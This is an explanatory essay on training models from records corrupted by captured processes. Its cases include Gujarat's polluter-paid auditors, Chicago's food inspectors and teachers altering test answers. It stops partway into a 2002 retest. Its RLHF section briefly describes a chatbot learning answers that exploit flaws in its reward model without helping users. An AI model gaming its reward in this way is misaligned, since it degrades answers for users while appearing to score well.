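# Learning from records produced by a systematically corrupted process

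## How a corrupted record differs from a noisy one

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples. Each example pairs a description with a label, such as an X-ray with its diagnosis or a loan application with whether the borrower repaid. An algorithm searches for a function that predicts the label from the description. The function should do well on average under the true distribution of cases and labels, as van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) put it in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, but the learner only gets a sample to train on.

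Training data is often a record of people's decisions, such as an inspector's checklist or a manager's rating of an employee. A learner can tolerate many accidental errors in such records. The process is captured when the person making the record gains from getting it wrong, or depends on someone who does. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Errors from a captured process tend to follow a pattern, and a learning algorithm picks up that pattern along with the others in the data.

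X stands for the features, which are whatever the learner can see about a case. Y* is the true label, which the learner usually does not see, and Y is the recorded label. In the cancer example from *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022), X is a set of biomarkers, Y* is whether the patient has the disease, and Y is the diagnosis in the file, which may be wrong. When there are only two classes, 1 marks a positive (such as a disease or a violation) and 0 marks a negative.

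### Three kinds of label error

Frénay and Kabán, in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, sort label errors by what the chance of an error depends on. In the simplest case it depends on nothing. Every label flips with the same probability ε, whatever the case looks like and whatever its true class:

P(Y ≠ Y* | X, Y*) = ε

A clerk who occasionally hits the wrong key produces a noisy record. Frénay and Kabán mention an estimate that about five per cent of entries in real databases contain encoding errors.

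The chance of an error can also depend on the true class. A medical test may miss one cancer in ten but raise a false alarm for only one healthy patient in fifty. Each class then has its own flip rate, the probability that a true label of that kind goes into the record as its opposite:

P(Y = 0 | X, Y* = 1) = ρ₊  and  P(Y = 1 | X, Y* = 0) = ρ₋

For the test just described, ρ₊ is 0.1 and ρ₋ is 0.02. Although X appears in both formulas, neither probability depends on it, so two patients with cancer run the same risk of a missed diagnosis even if their tumours are very different.

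Finally, the chance of an error can depend on the case itself, so the two constants become functions, ρ₊(x) and ρ₋(x). *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to misread than a sharp one. This can happen without dishonesty, but dishonesty nearly always takes this form, because an inspector with something to gain is lenient towards particular plants and has no reason to favour the rest.

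Collecting several labels for every case reduces only some kinds of error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides an annotator's error into parts due to the difficulty of the item, the annotator's standing tendencies, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. Asking the same annotator again averages out the effects of passing circumstances, but not the other two. Asking other annotators also averages out their tendencies, provided these push the labels in different directions. Annotators who all work for the same client may share the same tendencies, in which case adding more of them does little to reduce the error.

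### The same 200 errors, spread out or concentrated

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 inspected factories have the wrong label. The factories fall into four groups of 250 similar ones, and for simplicity, all the factories in a group have the same true label. A learner that is given only the features can do no better than give each group a single answer, and the natural choice is the label on most of the group's records.

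If the errors are random noise, spread evenly across the groups, each group has about 50 wrong labels and 200 right ones, so the majority is right in all four groups. The number of wrong labels in a group varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about six, but it would have to reach 125 to change the group's answer. More data makes this even less likely. The learner therefore ends up with a perfect rule even though one-fifth of the labels in the record are wrong.

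If all 200 errors instead fall in one group of 250 true violators, that group has 50 recorded violations and 200 clean reports, so the learner concludes that plants of this type obey the law. With a hundred times as many plants, there would be 5,000 recorded violations and 20,000 clean reports, and the learner would conclude the same thing with more confidence. The overall error rate is 20 per cent in both versions. Concentrated errors are systematic corruption because they follow a pattern that a learner can fit, and more data does not remove them.

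A short formula covers both versions. Write m*(x) for the share of true positives among cases with features x, and m(x) for the share of recorded positives. Then

m(x) = ρ₋(x) + (1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x)) · m*(x)

With even noise, both flip rates equal ε, and if ε is below one half, m(x) is above one half exactly when m*(x) is. In the spoiled group, ρ₊ is 0.8, ρ₋ is 0 and m* is 1, so the recorded share is 0.2.

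Theorists commonly assume that the two flip rates add up to less than one, so that the recorded label still carries some information about the true one. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* requires this at every x. The spoiled group meets the condition, since its flip rates are 0.8 and 0, but the majority vote is still wrong. A learner who knew that inspectors hide 80 per cent of violations in this group could solve the formula for m* and get the right answer, but a learner can't work out that rate from the 250 labels alone.

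Oyen and colleagues tested how the pattern of label errors affects accuracy by training a small neural network on synthetic data with up to ten classes. When errors were uniform, accuracy on clean test labels held up until the share of wrong labels approached (c − 1)/c for c classes, which is 90 per cent for ten classes. When all the errors in a class went to one wrong class, the limit dropped to 50 per cent. When errors depended on the features, accuracy could fall significantly with only 10 or 20 per cent of labels wrong. The most damaging pattern put the errors on the cases farthest from the boundary between classes, where the true label is clearest. Honest mistakes mostly happen near the boundary, where cases are hard to tell apart. Someone hiding violations has the most reason to alter the records of flagrant ones, so there is some reason to think a captured process produces the more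 damaging pattern.

Methods built to cope with bad labels can still fail when the corruption is systematic. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded images step by step (a dog loses contrast until its outline passes for a cat's) and had a pool of classifiers vote on the labels. Two popular methods, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of the resulting datasets in ways they did not when fallible raters made errors at a comparable rate.

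### Two worlds with one record

The spoiled group has violations on record for 50 of its 250 plants. That could mean that one plant in five breaks the limit and the inspectors report every violation, that every plant breaks it and they report one violation in five, or that 40 per cent of plants break it and they report half. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share reported, so any pair of values whose product is 0.2 fits the record equally well.

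Economists and statisticians discuss this as a problem of identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) calls a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given type, together with the model's assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. If more than one value remains, no estimator can be relied on to approach the true value as the sample grows. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call two explanations observationally equivalent when they imply the same distribution for the data. The honest world with few violations and the captured world with many are observationally equivalent.

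Van Rooyen and Williamson treat corruption as a map from the distribution of clean data to the distribution of corrupted data. If the learner knows the map and the map has an inverse, learning proceeds at the usual rate as data accumulates. The corruption only worsens the constants, so extra data makes up for it. But extra data may not help if two possible worlds produce the same corrupted data and call for different actions. Each action falls short of the best choice by some amount in each world. Every learner's worst-case loss is at least a quarter of the smallest sum of these two shortfalls that any action achieves, however large the sample. In the factory example, the two worlds look alike because the map itself is unknown.

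*A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) addresses this problem in the counts of reported sexual assaults that American colleges must publish each year. The total rose by nearly 50 per cent between 2014 and 2018, which could mean that more assaults occurred or that more victims reported them. It is impossible to tell which from the counts alone, because they depend only on the product λp, where λ is the rate of assaults and p is the probability that a victim reports one. Vague assumptions about λ and p do not solve the problem either, since under some standard "uninformative" starting assumptions the expected true number of assaults is infinite.

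Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, point out that without further assumptions, the data always fit a solution in which the reporting probability p equals 1 and the record is complete. An organisation accused of hiding violations can therefore always answer, correctly, that its figures are consistent with perfect honesty.

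### What can tell the worlds apart

The extra information has to come from outside the record. One source is independent remeasurement. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show how much a second inspector adds. One inspector's counts of defects again reveal only λp. Let two inspectors examine the same items independently, catching each defect with probabilities p₁ and p₂. Their average counts are λp₁ and λp₂. Their counts also rise and fall together, because an item with many defects tends to give both of them more to find, and under the model the covariance is λp₁p₂. Therefore

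λ = (mean count of inspector 1 × mean count of inspector 2) / covariance of the counts

Suppose the true rate is 10 defects per item and two inspectors catch 40 and 70 per cent of them. Their counts have means of 4 and 7 and a covariance of 2.8. Dividing the product of the means, 28, by the covariance gives the true rate of 10, even though both inspectors are unreliable and their detection rates are unknown. The estimate needs a fair number of items. In simulations with these values, its standard deviation was about 2.5 with 100 items and 1.0 with 500.

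The weak point is the assumption that the inspectors find defects independently. If each item had 20 defects and the manufacturer hid half of them where neither inspector could find them, both inspectors' counts would be the same as before, and the formula would still return 10. A second auditor may add very little if the same factory pays them or they see only what the factory shows them.

Researchers can often compare recorders even when nobody has arranged a second measurement. Chicago's health department grouped its restaurant inspectors by how often they cited critical violations. In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) found that the rates ranged from 2.5 per cent of inspections in the most lenient group to 41 per cent in the strictest. They looked at restaurants that more than one group had inspected and found that the gap came from the inspectors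 rather than from differences in how clean the restaurants were.

A model trained on these records to decide which restaurants to inspect first used the inspector's group as a feature. It moved the strict inspectors' restaurants up the list, and because inspectors worked in limited parts of the city, whole districts moved up with them. In two of Chicago's nine regions, the model's schedule would have found critical violations at least 10 days later than its citywide average. The model had looked successful because, averaged across the city, its schedule would have found violations a week sooner than the actual one. The comparison between inspectors proves that something is wrong with the labels, but finding out whether 2.5 or 41 per cent is closer to the truth requires checking the kitchens directly.

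Later outcomes can help when the recorder does not control them. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, recommend training a model on one outcome and checking its predictions against others that experts expect to be related to it. A child welfare agency might train a model to predict whether caseworkers substantiated an allegation, then check its predictions against later hospital admissions, because hospital staff do not share the caseworker's reasons for closing a file. Placement in foster care is a poorer check, because it can depend on the same agency's judgment.

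That leaves assumptions about the form of the error, which are common because they are easy to make. Brennan and colleagues describe models in which observed features drive both the true rate and the reporting rate. Two different settings of such a model can produce the same data unless the analyst knows in advance which way some feature pushes reporting, or has a feature that affects reporting but not the events themselves. Even then, identification may be weak in practice. In simulations with 50 observations, Brennan and colleagues could never rule out that a feature had no effect on reporting, however strong its true effect was.

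When a process is captured, the analyst often knows the direction of the error, because it is usually clear who gains. An auditor paid by a factory has reason to understate its pollution and little reason to overstate it. If we assume that none of the 250 plants was falsely accused, the number of violators is between 50 and 250. That range is wide, but it rules out the idea that errors in the two directions cancel out.

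Stronger assumptions narrow the range but can be wrong. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) names two sources for the information the counts lack: some counts known to be complete, which serve as a trusted sample, or prior distributions based on outside knowledge. Bradshaw and Blei had no complete counts, so they took priors from a national survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they reported them. Their results suggest that reporting rates rose over the period, which could explain the growing totals without a rise in assaults. The strength of this evidence depends on the survey, whose yearly estimates for people aged 18 to 20 ranged from 1.2 assaults per 1,000 in 2014, which the government flagged as statistically unreliable, to 10.1 in 2018.

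### Four ways a record goes wrong

The problem so far has mostly been false values, as when the plant broke the limit but the file lists it as compliant. Records also fail in other ways, and a remedy for one kind of failure can be useless against another.

A record can be missing outcomes. A court learns whether a defendant commits a new offence on bail only if a judge grants bail, so the outcome is blank for everyone else. This is called the selective labels problem, and it can occur even when every recorded label is accurate. Re-checking the entries cannot fill in the blanks, because those defendants were never released on bail.

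The choice of what to record can be biased, so that whether an actual event enters the record depends on where somebody was looking or who felt able to complain. Bradshaw and Blei's data include schools with as many as 36,000 students and no reported assaults in a year. Unlike the missing bail outcomes, the unreported assaults leave no blank entries to show an analyst where data are missing.

The record can also measure the wrong quantity. Guerdan and colleagues discuss health systems that wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need but trained models to predict the cost of their care. Even if every bill is correct and measuring again would give the same amount, cost differs from need, for instance when sick people have trouble getting treatment and so have small bills. Using cost as the label led to racial disparities in access to health resources.

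Guerdan and colleagues describe a thought experiment, the Oracle Test, that is good for catching this last problem. You imagine a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly, then ask what would still worry you. If the label is medical bills, you would still worry that bills might not reflect how much care patients need.

Real records usually combine several of these failures. An inspector's records contain three of them if the inspector visits only some plants, is lenient with a few of those, and checks paperwork instead of the smoke the public cares about.

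### Preference labels and reward models

The language models behind chatbots learn partly from records of human judgment, so everything above applies to them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer first trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then trains it further on examples of good replies written by people. These examples are expensive. For qualities like tone or harmlessness, there may also be no single correct reply to imitate, and most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. So the developer collects comparisons, in which an evaluator (a person, a group or another program) sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The recorded choice is called a preference label.

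Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and it is good to check recent sources. The preference label went to the longer answer.

From many such labels the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). It is often a language model whose final layer the developer has replaced with a single numerical output. Nobody ever observes the "correct" scores. What connects them to the evaluators' choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. For two answers A and B to the prompt x,

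P(evaluator prefers A to B) = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B)) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance. A lead of one point gives A a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices on record become as probable as possible under this formula.

The reward model then stands in for the evaluators. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers normally hold the chatbot back a little by maximising

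average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π is the chatbot in training, π_ref is the version it started from, KL measures how much their answers differ, and τ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, the chatbot can learn to give answers that exploit flaws in the reward model and are no better for the user.

In the notation used for the factories, X is the prompt with its two answers, Y is the preference label, and Y* is the answer that really is better. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only differences between scores. Adding five points to every answer changes none of the probabilities, which is harmless because the ranking stays the same. A less harmless ambiguity is whether a difference in scores reflects quality or the evaluators' bias. If evaluators choose confident answers over hesitant ones 73 per cent of the time, the confident answers may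 be one point better, or the two kinds may be equally good, with evaluators giving a one-point bonus for tone. Both explanations predict the same labels, so the reward model learns the same scores. An evaluator who follows South African politics would have picked the Ramaphosa answer because it was right, while one who had never heard of either man might have picked it because it sounded careful.

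## Pollution audits paid for by the polluter

Unlike most people who compare chatbot answers, Gujarat's pollution auditors had a financial stake in their judgments, because the factories they reported on were also their customers. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought government inspections were failing to enforce the pollution limits, ordered plants with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit by an outside team. The team spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Most of these teams worked for private audit firms, which the plants hired and paid directly.

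*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) explains how this arrangement rewarded leniency. A plant could shop around for a lenient auditor and make payment depend on what the report said. An auditor known to be lenient could expect more work from that plant and from others. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row and allowed the board to strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But the board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use, so it barely reviewed them. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), manufacturers called the programme useless because the board had never acted on the reports. In 2010 the High Court kept the audits and told the board to act on them.

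The low price of audits was evidence that some weren't done properly. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and plants under the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost roughly 40,000. A firm that did all of this for 24,000 rupees would have lost money on every audit, so at least some firms must have been skipping measurements and making up the numbers. Finding out how far those numbers were from the truth required measuring the pollution again.

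### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to change the auditors' terms at about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Chance decided which plants got the new terms. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors in 2009 and 2010, while the 233 in the treatment group came under a new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
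- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study, whatever the report said.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds, but these "back-checks" came unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

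The back-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same spots with the same methods as the auditors, typically about 10 days later. Their colleges were certified to audit only a more polluting class of plant, so they did not compete for these customers.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked plants in the control group. Nobody had warned those plants' auditors about possible back-checks, and the results affected neither the auditors' pay nor the board's view of the plants. These readings serve as a trusted sample because the people who took them had no evident reason to misreport, and the plants had little reason to pressure them to do so.

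### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in boiler smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded it, while the back-checks found that 59 per cent did.

The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit. Among control plants, 73 per cent of readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Such clustering is a common sign of falsified numbers, but correct readings can cluster too. Cleaning smoke costs money, so a plant might clean just enough to pass. Or industry might have persuaded the government to set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet.

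Both explanations require the plants' actual emissions to cluster just below the limit, as the readings in the auditors' reports did. The back-checks found no such clustering. Only 19 per cent of back-check readings fell in the band, and most of the rest were above the limit.

Some of the back-checks were far below the band. Duflo and colleagues suggest that when a plant was very clean, it was cheaper for the auditor to write down a reading just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. So a reading of 140 might have come from a plant emitting 300 or from one emitting 40. Anyone who ranked plants by these readings would have been misled about the clean plants as well as the dirty ones.

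### The same auditors under different terms

The new terms greatly reduced false reporting. Across all the pollutants, control auditors' reports showed compliance 28.8 percentage points more often than the back-checks. In the treatment group the gap was 23.4 points smaller, a reduction of about 80 per cent. However, 39 per cent of the treatment auditors' particulate readings were still in the suspicious band, compared with 14 per cent of the back-check readings in the same group.

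Differences in honesty between audit firms do not explain the result. Duflo and colleagues could check this because some firms audited plants in both groups at once (nine of the 42 firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second). Within the same firm, a reading from a treatment plant was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than one from a control plant, compared with 15 points when all firms were included. The same auditors gave different verdicts depending on who hired them and whether anyone checked their work, whereas in Chicago's restaurant inspections the differences were between inspectors judging the same kitchens.

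The within-firm evidence is weaker for the size of the errors. Control auditors understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the treatment removed about 70 per cent of this error. Within firms, the estimated reduction was half the original error and was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

Advance notice of the audits probably does not explain most of the 28.8-point gap in the control group. Plants knew the audit date and could run their cleaning equipment properly that day, so an honest auditor could record a low reading and an unannounced back-check a high one. But plants in the treatment group also knew their audit dates, and the gap there was only about five points, even though those plants had more reason to clean up for the day because their auditors were less likely to cover for them.

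The treatment plants also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of control plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research network behind the trial, reports a reduction of 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the estimated effect comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although other samples from those plants suggest that the extreme readings were real.

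The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The board's enforcement pattern probably explains this. When its inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. A plant far over the limit therefore risked much more from an accurate report than a plant just over it.

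### How many violations the auditors hid

The back-checks allow an estimate of the flip rate ρ₊, here the share of true violations that auditors recorded as compliant. In the control group, 55.7 per cent of back-check readings were within the limit, so 44.3 per cent were violations. Auditors reported compliance in 84.5 per cent of their readings, 28.8 percentage points more, and violations in the other 15.5 per cent.

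Suppose that errors run only one way, so that no auditor ever reports a violation at a plant that is within the limit. That is plausible when the plant is paying. Then ρ₋ is 0 and the formula for the recorded share becomes

15.5% = (1 − ρ₊) × 44.3%

which gives ρ₊ = 0.65. Auditors hid about 65 per cent of violations. If they also made some false accusations, the hidden share must have been higher to produce the same totals. With false accusations on 5 per cent of the clean readings, for example, it would be 71 per cent. The same calculation for the treatment group gives a flip rate of about 14 per cent.

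Once the flip rate is known, a regulator can estimate the true violation rate in audits that nobody re-measured by dividing the recorded rate by 0.35. For the readings just used, this necessarily returns 44.3 per cent, so other data provide a better test. Over the two years, all the audits from control plants put 17.2 per cent of readings above the limit, which gives a corrected rate of 49 per cent. The survey after the experiment found 43 per cent of control readings above the limit. The corrected figure is far closer to this than the recorded one, though the two should not match exactly because the survey came later and included plants that had never filed an audit.

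The correction assumes that auditors hid the same share of violations everywhere. They did not, as the control group's figures for different pollutants show:

| Readings | Violations by back-check | Violations by audit | Share hidden, if errors run one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants | 44.3% | 15.5% | 65% |
| Water pollutants | 46.2% | 18.9% | 59% |
| Air pollutants | 41.4% | 10.3% | 75% |
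| Particulate matter alone | 59% | 7% | 88% |

Using the overall flip rate would give a violation rate of 29 per cent instead of 41 for air pollutants, and 54 per cent instead of 46 for water. The correction would also leave the ranking of groups unchanged, because it divides every group's recorded rate by the same number. If the worst polluters buy the most lenient audits, an inspector following the corrected figures would still go to the wrong plants first. Correcting the ranking requires enough back-checks in each group to estimate its flip rate separately.

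A regulator who knows the exact flip rate still cannot tell which plants lied. Out of 1,000 typical control readings, 443 are violations, and the auditors report 155 of them. The other 288 are among the 845 readings marked compliant, of which 557 really are. Each compliant reading therefore has about a 34 per cent chance of being a violation, and the correction does not distinguish between them. A reading just under the limit deserves more suspicion than the average, but some plants really do emit that much. The regulator can estimate how many violations are missing from the file, but has no grounds for fining a particular plant without measuring its emissions on site.

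The 65 per cent estimate comes from a fairly small sample of 566 pairs of readings. The 28.8-point gap has a standard error of 2.3 points, so it is consistent with a flip rate from about 55 to 75 per cent, even treating the back-check rate as exact. The control plants in this sample were not selected at random, because Duflo and colleagues gave priority to those whose auditors also worked in the treatment group. Some evidence suggests that auditors became more accurate at control plants after a recent back-check, so these figures may understate misreporting when nobody was checking.

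Missing reports are a separate problem, because a flip rate can only correct reports that were filed. About 26 per cent of the control plants filed no audit in the first year and 36 per cent filed none in the second, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among them.

### Which part of the package worked

Plants in the treatment group got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that several would probably fail alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no back-checks can keep the extra money without doing better work. Back-checks do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. A randomly assigned auditor still can't measure pollution properly if the fee doesn't cover the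 cost.

The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. During the first year, pollution readings from treatment auditors had been drifting down, consistent with plants cutting their pollution. When the bonus began, the readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but nobody randomized its timing, and something else could have changed at the start of the year.

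The higher fee alone was probably not enough to make auditors report honestly. Treatment auditors received about 21,000 rupees more than the usual price, but the visits and tests that many had been skipping cost about 26,000, so an auditor who started doing the work properly ended up slightly worse off on average. Back-checks gave auditors a reason to do it anyway, because a firm that the board struck off would lose its future audits as well.

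A parallel trial tested whether the board could get the same result by sending its own people more often. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a 2013 report to one of the project's funders, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report that teams of retired board staff raised inspections at randomly chosen plants from about two a year to about four. The board cited these plants for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty. The result suggests that more monitoring may not change behaviour by itself.

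Two years is also a short time for people to learn how to get around a new system. Duflo and colleagues mention that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. A trusted sample can be corrupted too, especially once plants know how much depends on it.

### Audit reform after the trial

Gujarat adopted much of the package. According to 3ie, one of the trial's funders, the board approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012, and the revised scheme of January 2015 cited the study. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines required random assignment and double-checking of auditors' work. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the board's staff nor the audit firms have a say. Plants pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price, so they can no longer bargain over the fee and the findings together.

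It is less clear whether the reports stayed accurate across the whole state. J-PAL's account of the reform, updated in 2022, gives no new comparison of audits with back-checks. The follow-up research it describes mostly moved on to other ways of measuring and controlling pollution. In Surat, researchers used live particulate readings from continuous monitors in factory chimneys to test a market in pollution permits. Factories in the market cut emissions by 20 to 30 per cent compared with factories under the ordinary rules. Both groups had monitors, so the comparison measures the effect of the market and gives little evidence about whether monitors are harder to corrupt than auditors.

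The rest of India is now setting up outside audits. State pollution boards are badly short of staff, with 5,671 of their 11,562 posts vacant according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules under which registered private auditors can take samples and report violations. The rules call for random assignment and forbid auditors to have a financial interest in the plants they audit. But they also list, among an auditor's tasks, audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under audit. It is unclear how the choice of auditor can stay random if the company assigns the audit.

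The rules leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. Mongabay India points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest that arises when polluters pay their auditors, which was central to the Gujarat study. In March 2026 the government put the National Productivity Council, a public body, in charge of certifying auditors and monitoring their performance for five years. The council's website listed application forms for auditors as coming soon.

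## Test answers altered by teachers

The Gujarat back-checks exposed false readings because somebody returned to the plants and measured again. Repeating measurements is expensive, and it is usually too late to do so for old records. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for falsified school tests in Chicago using little more than the tests themselves. They had every answer that pupils in grades three to seven gave on the yearly Iowa Test of Basic Skills from 1993 to 2000, along with each pupil's other scores and background.

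The test was multiple choice, with one section on reading and three on mathematics. Afterwards, each school's teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets, erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, before sending them to the district office. From 1996 they had more reason to change the answers, because the district put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it could dismiss or reassign the whole staff of a school that failed to improve. It also began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. Y is the score on file, and Y* is the score the pupils would have earned without help.

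### A gain that disappears

In one class where Jacob and Levitt suspected cheating, pupils gained an average of 1.7 grade equivalents in a year (one is a normal year's progress), but their scores fell the next year. If somebody had changed their answers, a fall would be expected, because the pupils would have learned nothing extra to carry into the next test. When a good teacher produces a large gain, some of it usually lasts.

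To measure this, Jacob and Levitt ranked all the classes in the same subject, grade and year by their average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. They then followed the same pupils into the next year and calculated

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next scores 1.81. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 and then 0.50, which scores 1.15. A class in the middle both years scores 0.5. Squaring gives more weight to extreme ranks.

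Honest classes can have large swings too, since test scores are volatile. Chicago had already been using gains to choose which classes to retest. The Chicago Reporter described one principal's angry letter about the results. The district had audited one of his teachers three years in a row, and each retest confirmed the high gains.

### Answers the pupils were unlikely to give

The second signal comes from the individual answers. Jacob and Levitt first estimated how likely each pupil was to choose A, B, C or D on each question, based on how pupils with similar scores and backgrounds answered it. They then calculated four measures for each class:

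- **Identical blocks.** They looked at runs of three to seven consecutive questions, found pupils who gave the same answers throughout, and multiplied together the probabilities of those answers. The least likely block in the class became its score on this measure.
- **Overall similarity.** This is how far pupils in the class tended to give the same answers across the whole test, especially unexpected ones.
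- **Uneven similarity.** A class can give similar answers because of how its teacher taught the material. If somebody altered only certain questions, agreement will be extreme on those and ordinary on the rest.
- **Hard questions right, easy ones wrong.** They compared each pupil with others who had the same total score. Most pupils with a middling score get the easy questions right and miss the hard ones.

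If ten bright pupils each have a 90 per cent chance of answering each of the first five questions correctly, the probability that they all get all five right is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200. If fifteen weak pupils each have a 30 per cent chance of giving a particular answer to each of the last five questions, the probability that they all give those answers is 0.3⁷⁵, or about 1 in 10³⁹. These calculations treat the answers as independent, but classmates' answers are related because they share a teacher. Jacob and Levitt used such figures only to rank classes, so the error matters only if the dependence differs between classes.

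They ranked the classes on each measure and added up the four squared ranks to get an overall score, ANSWERS.

### Why a class had to fail both tests

If we flag the top 5 per cent of 10,000 results for score swings, where each result is for one class on one section of the test, we get 500 results, most of them honest by Jacob and Levitt's estimates. If we also require the answers to be in the most suspicious 5 per cent, and the two signals are unrelated in honest classes, only about 25 results would meet both conditions by chance. In Chicago about 130 in 10,000 did. The excess of roughly 105 is an estimate of the number of falsified results, and it suggests that about four in five of the results meeting both conditions were false.

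Jacob and Levitt's own estimate allows for a weak relationship between the signals in honest classes. They measured this relationship among classes between the 50th and 75th percentiles for suspicious answers, where they expected few cheats, and extrapolated it to the classes with the most suspicious answers. Among those classes, the share with large score swings was far higher than projected. The estimate assumes that the relationship in honest classes stays the same at the extremes, and that the cheating classes would have looked like the others if nobody had cheated.

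Depending on the cutoffs, the estimated share of classes with cheating ranges from 1.1 to 2.1 per cent on a given section, and from 3.4 to 5.6 per cent on at least one of the four sections. Jacob and Levitt summarise this as serious cheating in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms a year.

Two checks support the estimate. Shuffling pupils into imaginary classes gave an estimated cheating rate slightly below zero, so the method doesn't produce apparent cheating from ordinary data. Flags also clustered in the same classes. A class flagged on three sections was more than 50 times as likely to be flagged on the fourth as a class with no other flags.

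### Cheating followed the incentives

Cheating rose after 1996 in the classes most at risk under the new rules. *To Catch a Cheat*, Jacob and Levitt's account for general readers in Education Next, reports that for a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the likelihood of cheating by about 29 per cent and the end of automatic promotion raised it by about 43 per cent. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. The threat of probation was apparently enough to increase cheating, since the district never replaced the staff of an elementary school on probation during these years.

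Cheating was about 50 per cent more likely when teachers gave the test to their own pupils. It was 65 per cent less likely in classes that combined two grades, where a cheating teacher would have to work with two sets of correct answers.

An early version of the analysis, which The Chicago Reporter covered, found that cheating in reading rose 75 per cent after probation began. Cheating in mathematics, which did not count towards probation, did not rise. But the early version found only a slight effect from holding pupils back, so the evidence on the promotion policy is less consistent.

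### The 2002 retest

In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's schools, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to help choose which classes the district would retest that spring. They report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002) that trained district staff gave 117 classes a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original, and closely guarded the answer sheets.

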